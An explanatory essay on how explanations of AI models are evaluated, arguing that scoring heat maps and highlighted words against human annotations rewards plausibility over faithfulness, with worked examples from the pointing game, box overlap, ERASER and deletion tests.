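# Judging explanations of AI models by what people expect: how it favours human-like reasoning over accurate accounts

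## What it means to grade an explanation against a human answer key

An explanation of an AI model's output is any account of why the model gave that output. People want explanations because most current models are neural networks, which compute their answers from millions or billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from those numbers. The field that develops methods for producing explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. For an image model, the explanation is usually a heat map, an overlay marking the regions of the picture that the method rates as important to the model. For a text model, it may be a set of highlighted words, and a language model can also write out its reasons in sentences.

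Two methods can give conflicting explanations of the same decision, so researchers need some way to grade them. A convenient way is to have people mark what they consider the right evidence, such as by drawing a box around the dog in a photograph or underlining the words that show a film review to be hostile. Researchers then use this record, called a human annotation, as the answer key and score the explanation by how well it matches. A common score for images divides the area that the explanation's heat map and the box share by the total area they cover. A looser score, the pointing game, checks only whether the map's strongest point falls inside the box.

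Grading explanations against a human answer key is very common. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 papers that proposed ways to evaluate explanations and sorts the measures into 41 families. The largest family, with 119 papers, compares explanations with an answer key that comes with the dataset. People supplied the key in 69 of those papers, and in the other 50 the researchers built it into artificial data. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites an earlier survey of papers that introduced new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that tested their method quantitatively, 68 measured its agreement with human expectations, the most popular of the survey's twelve criteria.

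### Plausibility and faithfulness

Such a score measures plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people or how closely it matches a human annotation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

Herman (2017) drew an early version of the distinction in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. Herman called an explanation "descriptive" if it stays as close to the model as its format allows, and "persuasive" if it gives up some of that closeness to suit the reader. A persuasive explanation need not be meant to mislead. A decision tree forty levels deep is too much for anyone to take in, and cutting it to ten levels makes it persuasive in Herman's sense. Herman worried about testing explanations on people, because they understand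 and trust an explanation more readily when it fits what they already believe. If those beliefs are wrong, the test at some point starts to favour explanations that match them over explanations that match the model.

Herman also expected the effect to build up over time. Methods that score well get published and copied, and a field can drift toward human taste without anyone knowing which feature of the methods earned the scores. Herman had no experiment to support this argument. Explanation is an unusual task, though, because an explanation has to be true of the model, whatever people expect. In machine translation, success means doing what a good human translator does, so a bias toward human habits does little harm.

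Two years later, Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the existing tests along similar lines. They classed tests that use boxes around objects, or rationales (the words or sentences that annotators mark as the evidence for a decision), as tests of "persuasibility", their term for an explanation's usefulness to its human users. They treated tests of faithfulness separately. They also warned that, because doctors' knowledge does not cover every disease, people should not casually reject a medical explanation for failing to match that knowledge.

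Later reviews cite the definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). To show the harm in confusing how convincing an explanation is with how faithful it is, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst kind, worse than an obviously bad one, because the judge acts on it.

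Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines for testing faithfulness bear directly on human answer keys. One is to keep human judgement of an explanation's quality out of the test. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. For the same reason, people cannot supply correct examples to train on. The other guideline is to keep out human "gold labels", the answers people have recorded as correct. An explanation method should work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a test built on gold labels brings in people's ideas of what the model *should* have done.

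The argument about human judgement is a good one, but it doesn't apply when people have planted the model's reasons themselves. They then know what those reasons are and can judge whether an explanation is faithful to them. A whole class of tests depends on this.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that measuring whether explanations make people better at a task does not show whether the explanations are accurate. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it, since they would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, but every highlight would misrepresent what the model had used. Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found that several other papers also warn that how convincing an explanation is and how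 correct it is are separate questions.

### The assumption behind the score

Treating a match with a human annotation as evidence about a model assumes that the model's reasons are the same as people's. A box around a dog is a fair answer key for a heat map if the model recognises dogs by looking at the dog. Otherwise, the box doesn't show what the heat map should highlight.

Dembinsky and colleagues identify a version of this assumption as central to this family of tests: "accurate model predictions imply alignment with the intended rationale". They don't endorse it, and elsewhere in the review they write that there is no reason to assume that the two rationales align. We should expect some overlap between a model's reasons and ours, because models learn from photographs that people took and labels that people chose, and a model that ignored dogs would be unlikely to identify them correctly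 thousands of times. But we don't know how large the overlap is, and we can't measure it by comparing explanations with boxes drawn by people.

A model can reach a correct answer through a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but fails elsewhere, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. It can also use good evidence that the annotators did not think of. The answer key can miss both because, as *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out, the prior knowledge in it is independent of the model. An annotator would draw the same box whichever model the researchers tested. The paper also notes that the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces the outlines in a picture, can look like a sensible heat map even though it has nothing to do with how any model reached its prediction.

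Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, relying on the object in 60 of them and on the background, such as the snow behind a husky, in the other 40. People have drawn a box around the object in every image, and an explanation earns a point when it matches the box. A method that always marks the region the model used scores 60, although it is right about the model all 100 times. Another method marks the object every time, whatever the model used, and scores 100 while being right about the model only 60 times.

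So the test ranks the two methods in the wrong order, and it would do so with any mixture. If the model used the object in 95 images, the accurate method would score 95 and the other would still score 100. The two methods would tie only if the model used the object every time. Some researchers recommend leaving out the model's mistakes, but that changes nothing here because the model made none. The test can still catch a method that marks random patches of sky. But developers most need to know about the 40 images where the model relies on the background, because it may well fail when the husky is standing on grass. For those images, the higher-scoring method hides the model's reliance on the background.

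The score is no easier to interpret for someone looking at a single heat map. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that an odd-looking map may mean that either the model or the explanation method has gone wrong, and the viewer cannot tell which. A sensible-looking map is also ambiguous, because a faulty method can produce a reassuring map of a faulty model.

The score also depends on who supplies the answer key. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) uses hate speech detection as its example. Annotators with different backgrounds read the same message differently and give different reasons for their verdicts, so a single reference explanation reduces several defensible views to one standard. Expertise also matters, since technical vocabulary may convince a lay reader to accept a medical explanation that a doctor can see is flawed. Collecting several annotations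 from suitable people would make the score a better measure of plausibility, but it would not solve the problem with the 40 images.

### What a higher score selects

A score against human annotations depends on the model and the explanation method together. Researchers use these scores to choose different things, and how much the assumption matters depends on what they are choosing.

If they keep the model as it is and compare explanation methods, as in the 60/40 example, the score can reward inaccuracy outright. Jin, Li and Hamarneh compare an explanation method to the lens of a telescope or microscope, which is good if it shows what is there, whether or not people expected it.

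Now suppose they keep the method fixed and change the model. If the method is the accurate one and further training brings the model to use the object in 90 images, the score rises from 60 to 90 because the model has changed. That change may be a real improvement. Jin and colleagues accept that training for plausibility can lead a model to learn features more like the ones people use and to make fewer errors. But they deny that the higher score is evidence for the quality of the explanation method, which has stayed the same.

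A third use is to train an explainer directly on human answers. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the textual form, in which a separate component learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations that people wrote. In the invented example, an explainer trained on the boxes could reach a perfect score by learning to find objects, without using the classifier whose decisions it is supposed to explain. Its explanations might be faithful by chance, but its training does not reward faithfulness.

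### Understandable form and expected content

A defender of human answer keys can reply that explanations are for people, and that an explanation nobody can understand is useless however faithful it is. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) makes plausibility a prerequisite for intelligibility for roughly this reason. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes further and suggests that users may be better served by explanations that fit their context and established patterns of reasoning than by exhaustive detail about an algorithm. The users in that work never said they wanted to understand how the algorithm worked. But the paper also recognises that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being faithful to the model or true.

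Jin, Li and Hamarneh reply that an explanation should come in a form people understand but need not have the content they expect. Their example is a model that tells bees from flies. A heat map over the bee's body is easy to follow, because viewers supply the rest of the reasoning from what they know about bees. A heat map over another part of the picture leaves them guessing. If a line of text adds that the model went by the flower, the explanation becomes clear. It is still implausible, because a flower doesn't identify a bee, but it tells viewers something worth knowing about the model. Jin and colleagues conclude that expected content is enough to make an explanation understandable but isn't necessary, and that a field that selects for it will neglect other ways of being clear. This seems right, and the weak step in the intelligibility argument is therefore the one from "people must be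 able to follow it" to "it must agree with them".

Jin and colleagues also claim that plausibility is useful only if explanations are more plausible when the model's decision is correct. They assume that the explanations are reasonably faithful and consider a person deciding whether to accept a model's advice. People accept advice more readily when the explanation looks right. They prove that if explanations look equally right for good and bad advice, the person and the model together can never do better than the more accurate of the two alone.

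A made-up example shows why. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%. The doctor accepts the model's advice in 70% of cases, regardless of whether it is correct, and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is right 80% of the time. The team's accuracy is then 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87%. If explanations were more plausible when the advice was correct, so that the doctor accepted 95% of the correct advice and only 20% of the incorrect advice, the team's accuracy would be 95.5%, higher than that of the model or the doctor alone.

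The condition is not always met. In two medical imaging tasks, earlier work by the same group found no statistical difference in plausibility between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions. On another task, grading brain tumours from MRI scans, plausibility had a correlation of around 0.3 to 0.4 with the quality of the model's decision across sixteen methods. A study of 35 neurosurgeons gives some support for the link between plausibility and acceptance. Each neurosurgeon graded 25 scans with a model's help and rated how well its heat maps matched their clinical judgement. The support is limited because a doctor who ends up agreeing with the model may have reached that view independently.

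Jin and colleagues conclude that explanation methods should not aim for plausibility, though it can be a step in measuring something else, such as whether users catch the model's errors. This conclusion allows tests on people, which Dembinsky and colleagues still call the gold standard for judging whether explanations help them.

### Tests without a human answer key

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires examining the model itself. A deletion test removes the parts of the input that an explanation calls important and measures how the model's output changes. In the invented example, blanking out the snow in a background image should change the model's answer, while blanking out the husky should not. That result would show that the method that always marks the object is unfaithful on such images.

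A planted-answer test checks an explanation method on a model built or trained so that its real reasons are known in advance. For instance, researchers might put a small marker into some training images, teach the model to respond to it, and then see whether the explanation method finds the marker. Planted-answer tests are the exception to Jacovi and Goldberg's rule about human judgement.

Deletion tests and planted answers both have weaknesses. An output may stay the same after a deletion because the input held a second copy of the same evidence, and an image with a hole in it is unlike anything the model saw in training. The difficulties are greater with language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that such a model may still predict a review's sentiment after every word expressing sentiment has been removed, and that a change as small as a missing comma can alter an answer. Planted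 answers are more secure, provided the model learned only the planted reason, but success on a model with a planted marker is only indirect evidence about a model without one.

Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to pass every such test. An explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will differ from that reasoning on at least one input. They therefore asked for faithfulness to be judged by degree instead of as a yes or no, based on how far researchers can rely on a method for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs.

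## Heat maps scored against boxes drawn by people

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixels and scores each category it knows, such as "dog" or "sink". Each heat map explains one of those scores. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) pointed out in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* that most methods for making heat maps do not first define what makes a region important. Instead, researchers check the finished maps, either by comparing them with the objects in the picture or by changing the highlighted regions and watching the model's output.

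### How a heat map is made

Some methods work from inside the network. The simplest computes, for each pixel, how much the dog score would change if the pixel changed very slightly, and marks the pixels with the largest effect. Grad-CAM, one of the best-known methods, works on a coarser scale. The network turns the picture into a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM takes the grids from a late layer, adds them together, giving more weight to those that affect the dog score most, and enlarges the result to cover the picture.

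Other methods don't need access to the network's internals. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) describes one called RISE. It covers random patches of the picture, runs the network on the partly hidden copy, records the dog score, and repeats this with new patches. The heat map is the average of the patterns of visible patches, each weighted by its score, so a pixel is hot if the score tended to be high when that pixel was visible. About 300 copies are usually enough for a coarse map, but a detailed one may take tens of thousands.

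### The pointing game

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game. The researchers choose a photograph and a category that they know is in it, say "sheep", and make a heat map for the network's sheep score. If the hottest pixel on the map lies on any of the sheep that annotators have marked, they count a hit, and otherwise a miss. The accuracy for each category is hits / (hits + misses), and the final score is the average over all the categories. Because some methods produce very coarse maps, Zhang and colleagues also accepted a point up to 15 pixels outside the marked area.

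They played the game on two sets of everyday photographs. VOC07 has 4,952 test images with boxes around the objects. COCO is larger, and its pictures are more crowded and have traced outlines instead of boxes. The game is trivial when the target is large, so they also reported results for a difficult subset, in which the target fills less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present.

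Zhang and colleagues wanted to locate objects using a network trained only on labels for whole images. Boxes drawn by people are the right standard for that task, because the goal is to find the object. The pointing game doesn't consider whether the network would have classified the image correctly. This becomes a problem when researchers use the game to grade explanations. By 2019, Fong and colleagues were describing comparison with human annotations as a common way to evaluate heat map methods.

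One of Zhang and colleagues' own examples shows how the two purposes can conflict. Their map for "sink" was hottest on the faucet. They list this as a failure and explain that faucets and sinks often appear together. But if the network had learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map was accurate and the network was at fault. Elsewhere in the paper, a map for "father" concentrates on the child in the picture. The pointing game would count this map as a miss, as it would the sink map, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as a discovery about what the network has learned.

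### What pointing at the middle scores

A useful comparison is a method that always points at the centre of the picture, without using the network. The table gives results, in per cent, that Fong and colleagues obtained with the network VGG16. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are variants of the plain gradient method that aim for cleaner maps by changing how the signal travels back through the network.

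| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.6 | 42.4 | 27.8 | 19.5 |
| Deconvolution | 67.5 | 44.2 | 30.7 | 23.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 | 53.0 | 39.1 | 31.4 |
| Plain gradient | 76.3 | 56.9 | 37.7 | 31.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 74.0 | 54.2 | 49.0 |

Always pointing to the centre of the image scores 69.6% on VOC07, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Deconvolution scored slightly lower. If a paper reported 70% for a new method without this baseline, readers would not know that the method barely improved on pointing to the centre.

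Grad-CAM's heat maps evidently carry information about what the network responds to, so the baseline doesn't show that heat maps in general ignore the network. Grad-CAM beat the baseline by 17 points across all the VOC07 images and by almost 32 on the difficult ones. In a picture with several kinds of object, a method needs some information about where the requested one is, and Grad-CAM can get that only from the network.

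Still, 86.6% doesn't measure the accuracy of Grad-CAM's explanations. A perfectly faithful method would miss whenever the network relied on something outside the box, such as a faucet, so nobody knows what it would score. The missing 13.4 points could come from Grad-CAM's errors or from the network's reliance on such things, and the game can't separate the two.

The score also changes for reasons that have little to do with the explanation method. When Fong and colleagues switched from VGG16 to a newer network, ResNet50, the score for one version of Zhang and colleagues' method rose from 79.9% to 90.7% on VOC07. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, enlarged the photographs by half before making the maps. The plain gradient method's score rose from 76.3% to 84.6%, most of the way to Grad-CAM's original score.

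### Intersection over union

The other common score measures how closely the heat map matches the whole object. Researchers keep only the part of the heat map above some threshold, draw the tightest box around it, and compare that box with the one a person drew. The area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together, is called the intersection over union, and the usual pass mark is 0.5.

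Suppose an annotator's box around a dog covers 10,000 pixels. The box from the heat map covers 8,000, of which 6,000 fall inside the annotator's. Together they cover 10,000 + 8,000 − 6,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the score is 6,000 / 12,000 = 0.5, and the map just passes. A second map marks only the dog's head, which covers 2,000 pixels inside the annotator's box. It scores 2,000 / 10,000 = 0.2 and fails, though it would have scored a hit in the pointing game. If the network recognises dogs by their heads, the second map is the more accurate of the two.

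Two scores that both rely on human boxes ranked two versions of Zhang and colleagues' method in opposite orders. The basic version makes a map for, say, "elephant". The contrastive version subtracts a map for "not elephant", which leaves only the most distinctive parts of the animal. On a network called GoogLeNet, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on VOC07, compared with 79.3% for the basic version. But on a test of box overlap, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of images, compared with 38.7% for the basic version. Neither score measures which version was more faithful to the network.

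The choice of threshold also matters. Elliott and colleagues applied several kinds of threshold to the same maps, tuning each one. With a threshold on the map's raw values, integrated gradients (a relative of the plain gradient method) failed on 44% of images and Zhang and colleagues' method on 48%. With a threshold scaled to each map's average, integrated gradients failed on 48% and Zhang and colleagues' method on 44%.

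All of these numbers come from networks designed in 2014 and 2015, which are now outdated, but the practice has continued. Dembinsky and colleagues, whose literature search ended in January 2025, describe tests based on human annotations as "widely used" and warn that pointing at the centre can score well on them. They list eleven papers under the pointing game and nine under box overlap, but those figures understate how common the scores are, because the review leaves out papers that only applied an existing measure. The review also doesn't show what share of new work on heat maps relies on boxes.

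### Good-looking maps of a ruined network

Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps without using boxes in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and made the heat maps again at each stage. By the end the network could no longer recognise anything, so a map that reflected what the network had learned should have changed completely.

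For some popular methods the map hardly changed. Guided backpropagation, and a combination of it with Grad-CAM, still traced the object's outline. The plain gradient method's map did change, as it should. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues retrained the network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training pictures, and checked whether the maps changed. As Sakowicz notes, the maps of randomised networks looked no less convincing than those of working ones, and at the time many papers judged their maps by eye.

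Scoring the maps against boxes would not have revealed that guided backpropagation fails the randomisation check, which the plain gradient method passes. In the table above, their pointing game scores on VOC07 are nearly the same, at 75.9% for guided backpropagation and 76.3% for the plain gradient. On ResNet50, guided backpropagation scores higher, with 77.2% against 72.3%. This makes sense if a method mostly traces outlines, because the objects people draw boxes around tend to have strong outlines.

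Passing the check shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and such a map can still mislead. But the check is easy to run, and both Fong and colleagues and Elliott and colleagues ran it on their own methods. As Elliott and colleagues randomised more layers, the heat spread from the object to other objects and textured areas, and then mostly disappeared.

### Deletion tests beside the pointing game

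Sakowicz ran the pointing game alongside a deletion test called the Alteration Game, which extends a test by RISE's developers. The Alteration Game erases pixels in batches of 224, from hottest to coldest. After each batch, the network rescores the category using what remains of the picture. If the heat map has found what the network relies on, the score should drop sharply early on. The test can also run in reverse, restoring the hottest pixels first to a blank or blurred picture, and the score should then climb early. The area under the curve of scores summarises the result.

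Sakowicz used both games to detect classifiers that have learned to recognise something "in an effective, yet counterintuitive way". If a map for "husky" is hottest on the snow, it counts as a miss in the pointing game. Erasing the snow then helps to show whether the map is wrong or the network relies on the background.

Methods can also rank differently in the two games. Sakowicz modified RISE to use irregular polygons instead of square patches. On a large set of ImageNet photographs, the change modestly but consistently improved scores in the Alteration Game, but it improved pointing game scores only when the patches were large. The difference was larger in Elliott and colleagues' results. Fong and colleagues' method had the best pointing score on pictures of the original size, 88.0%. Guided backpropagation pointed far less accurately but had a better deletion score, 0.14 compared with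 0.16 for Fong and colleagues' method (lower is better). The two tests used different networks and photographs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

But I would not treat the deletion score as the truth when judging the boxes. When Elliott and colleagues blurred their own heat maps, the deletion score got worse, rising from 0.07 to 0.12, while the score for restoring pixels, which is based on the same idea, got better, rising from 0.54 to 0.63.

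### Planting the answer in the picture

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty by making pictures in which they control what is useful to the network. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects, such as dogs, into photographs of scenes. They used the same pictures to train one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Each kind of object appeared in every kind of scene, so a dog in the picture didn't help the second network identify the scene.

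Whatever the networks' exact weights, a correct explanation should therefore show the dog's pixels mattering more to the network that names objects than to the one that names scenes. Yang and Kim found that some widely used methods were more prone than others to false positives, meaning that they marked features as important when those features had little effect on the network's output. Scoring the maps against an annotator's box around the dog could not have revealed this, because a map of the scene network that wrongly highlighted the dog would have received a perfect score.

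Dembinsky and colleagues describe another design, in which researchers stitch several photographs into a mosaic so that the evidence for a category lies in one tile. The review also cautions that artificial pictures can allow more than one valid reason for an answer. A network may find a cue the designers overlooked, such as a visible edge where they pasted the dog. Yang and Kim's comparison of two networks reduces this risk because it requires only that the object matter more to one network than to the other.

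### Doctors prefer a map with something missing

People mind some departures from their expectations more than others. In *The XAI alignment problem*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) report a study in which neurosurgeons assessed heat maps for a model that graded brain tumours from scans. The doctors preferred maps that left out some important features to maps that marked unexpected regions, which were confusing and took effort to interpret. Some still asked why an incomplete map highlighted certain features and not others.

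Box overlap does not reflect the neurosurgeons' preference. Suppose the tumour covers 1,000 pixels. A map that marks half of it and nothing else scores 500 / 1,000 = 0.5. A map that marks the whole tumour and another 1,000 pixels of apparently healthy tissue scores 1,000 / 2,000, which is also 0.5. The neurosurgeons' preference suggests that they would choose the first map. The pointing game would count the first map as a hit, and the second as a miss if its hottest pixel lay in the healthy tissue.

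But if the model did use the healthy tissue, the second map shows what the doctors most need to know, because the model has either picked up a fault in the data or found a sign of disease that they have not learned to look for. Selecting methods by what doctors like would tend to remove that information and leave reassuring maps.

People are also not very good at using explanations to spot errors. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, on nearly 1,000 participants, who found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In a harder task, participants saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation but without the category's name, and had to choose the correct one. In some versions of this task they were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

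### When experts cannot see the cue

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya and colleagues, 2022) describes networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other medical images. Radiologists cannot do this by looking at the images, so, unlike in the earlier cases, an annotator could not draw a box.

The networks predicted patients' race from X-rays with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, and performance remained high on images from sources outside the training data. AUC is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient from a group than to a randomly chosen patient outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an ordinary explanation. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55 and the pattern of diseases with an AUC of 0.61, so neither could account for the result.

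They also degraded the images. One filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine detail, until the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray, but the networks could still predict race. This ability persisted across different parts of the anatomy and across both coarse and fine detail, which suggests that the information is not confined to one place.

Heat maps can't be scored against human annotations here, because there are none for this task. Researchers could borrow boxes from another task, such as boxes around the heart, but then a map that pointed at the heart would count as a hit even though the boxes were drawn for something else. A faithful map might be warm nearly everywhere, so it would overlap poorly with any box they chose. Even then, it would show a doctor only where the network found its information, not what that information was. Outside the experiment,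 a network trained to diagnose disease could use the same signal without any radiologist noticing.

Like a deletion test, the filtering experiments removed information and measured what the networks could still do, without relying on anyone's idea of the right evidence. They ruled out several explanations but did not identify the cue.

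## Highlighted words scored against annotators' highlights

Annotators can provide a better standard for judging explanations with text than with pictures. A box around a dog records where the dog is, but researchers use it as a record of why the picture counts as a dog. Someone who highlights the damning words in a film review is marking reasons to call the review negative. But these are the annotator's reasons for the correct answer, and a model may have reached the same answer from other words.

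Much of the work on this problem uses *ERASER*, a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019). They converted seven existing datasets to a common format, each with texts, correct answers and human rationales, and proposed a set of scores to go with them.

### The seven tasks and their highlights

The lengths below are averages in tokens, which here are words and punctuation marks. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how much annotators agree on what to highlight. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

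| Dataset | Task | Length | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | not measured |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Decide whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.85 |
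| MultiRC | Decide whether an answer to a question about a passage is right | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a common-sense question | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 0.74 |

The kappas for BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI are somewhat inflated, because they measure each annotator's agreement with a majority vote that includes that annotator's own vote.

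Most of the rationales came with the original datasets. Some of the original annotators had marked only enough evidence to justify the answer, so DeYoung and colleagues paid for fuller highlights on part of the test data. Two fluent English speakers marked all the evidence in 200 film reviews, taking about five minutes per review. Four medical professionals did the same for 125 trial reports, taking about half an hour per report, and crowdworkers marked 199 of the BoolQ passages.

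The highlights used for scoring covered far more words when annotators were asked to mark all the evidence. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, report that the original film review rationales cover 7.2% of the words on average and the fuller ones 31.4%.

### Agreement scores and deletion scores

ERASER has two families of scores. The first measures agreement with people, and its simplest member is token F1. Precision is the share of the explanation's highlighted words that the annotators also highlighted. Recall is the share of the annotators' words that the explanation found. F1 combines them:

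F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second family consists of deletion tests, which are meant to measure faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its own answer after reading the whole text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the highlights include everything the model needed, deleting them should lower its confidence a lot, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. Sufficiency measures how much confidence drops when the model is given only the highlights. If they are enough for the answer, confidence should drop very little, so a low sufficiency score is good.

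In an invented example, a film review reads, "Dull, slow and lifeless, this is the third *Moonbase* film." A model gives it a 0.95 probability of being negative. The model has learned to rely mostly on the title, because critics panned nearly every *Moonbase* film in the training data. Annotators highlight "dull", "slow" and "lifeless", while an explanation method highlights "dull", "third" and "Moonbase". Each set contains three words, so neither has the advantage of removing more text when its words are deleted.

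| | Annotators' highlights | The method's highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Probability after deleting them | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Probability from them alone | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The method shares one word of three with the annotators, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 1/3. The annotators' own words would score 1 by definition. Yet removing those words barely changes the model's output, and it still calls "and this is the third *Moonbase* film" negative with 90% confidence. A developer who saw only the F1 scores would discard the method's explanation, which is the one that reveals the shortcut.

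### When the two families disagree

DeYoung and colleagues found a milder version of this conflict in real film reviews. They compared three ways of scoring the words for the same model. The first used attention, the weights the model puts on words when it combines them. The second used gradients, as in the simplest heat maps. The third, LIME, repeatedly deletes random words and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

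Attention matched people's highlights best, scoring 0.417 on a version of the agreement score for methods that rate every word. Gradients scored 0.385, LIME 0.280 and random ratings 0.259. The three methods ranked in the opposite order on comprehensiveness, where LIME scored 0.187, gradients 0.142, attention 0.129 and random ratings 0.058.

On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME came first on both agreement and comprehensiveness, so the conflict doesn't appear everywhere. LIME may have an advantage in any deletion test because it works by deleting words. Brinner and Zarrieß make the same point about Shapley sampling, which adds words to a text in random order and records how the prediction changes. In their comparison on film reviews, Shapley sampling had by far the best comprehensiveness, 0.728, and a middling F1 of 0.428.

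Brinner and Zarrieß's own method had the best F1, 0.473, and a comprehensiveness of 0.518. It looks for the words that matter to the model but favours connected phrases over scattered words, because people find phrases easier to understand. When they switched that preference off, F1 fell to 0.447 and comprehensiveness rose slightly, to 0.535. So the preference for phrases brought the highlights closer to the annotators' but made them slightly less faithful by this test.

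ERASER also includes models built in two parts, where the first part selects words from the text and the second classifies the text from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues count the selected words as faithful by construction, since the second part sees nothing else. They trained one such model on e-SNLI with and without human rationales. Token F1 was 0.692 with the rationales and 0.379 without, while task scores were nearly the same, at 0.917 and 0.903. Both versions are equally faithful in this sense, so the gap in F1 doesn't reflect a difference in faithfulness. It shows that two models can do a task about equally well using quite different words.

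In *BAGEL*, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) therefore treat agreement with human rationales as a test of the model, and object to calling it the accuracy of an explanation. This use is sensible, but it works only if the explanation method is already known to be faithful.

### How human highlights do on the deletion tests

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied the deletion tests to the annotators' highlights themselves. They used four kinds of model and six datasets, four of them from ERASER. The simplest model was logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, and the most accurate was RoBERTa, a neural network. They reversed the sufficiency score so that both scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better.

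Human rationales often scored poorly. Their comprehensiveness with RoBERTa was between 0.3 and 0.5, so the model often kept much of its confidence after every word people had marked was removed. Comprehensiveness was far lower with the older models. But in five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, both older methods. The highlights were the same for every model, so these differences came entirely from the models.

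The scores also varied with the answer. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a Wikipedia comment contains a personal attack, and annotators highlighted the attacks. Harmless comments usually have no highlighted words to delete, so their comprehensiveness is close to zero. In FEVER, deleting the evidence mattered more when the text refuted the claim than when it supported it.

Some scores were low because annotators missed relevant words. In one comment with two insults, an annotator marked only one. The model still recognised an attack from the other, so comprehensiveness was 0.001. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, an annotator did not highlight the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005.

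But the deletion tests can mislead too. Carton and colleagues give the example of a harmless comment, "makes sense . have a good one .", in which the annotators highlighted nothing. This empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency because the model predicts no attack when given no text. In another case, the annotators highlighted "sits" and "laying", which are enough to show that two sentences about a man on a couch contradict each other. The model hadn't learned that these words conflict, so a good rationale scored 0.002 for sufficiency.

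They address the first problem by comparing each score with what the model does on an empty text. Suppose the model in the *Moonbase* example gives an empty review a 0.50 chance of being negative. Deleting words should then lower its confidence by at most about 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. The annotators' highlights account for 0.05 / 0.45, or 11% of that, and the method's for 0.40 / 0.45, or 89%. With this correction, the gap between the two answers in FEVER mostly disappeared, which suggests that it came from the model's default guess. The gaps in the film reviews and MultiRC remained.

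A harder problem is that a few isolated words don't look like the texts a model was trained on. Carton and colleagues therefore trained new copies of RoBERTa on the human rationales alone. In four of the six datasets, these copies classified the rationales more accurately than a model trained on full texts, with a significant gain on e-SNLI. Human highlights had therefore seemed insufficient partly because their format was unfamiliar to the model. In MultiRC, the model trained on full texts became more accurate when it read only the rationale, although its sufficiency score of 0.85 implied that it had lost something.

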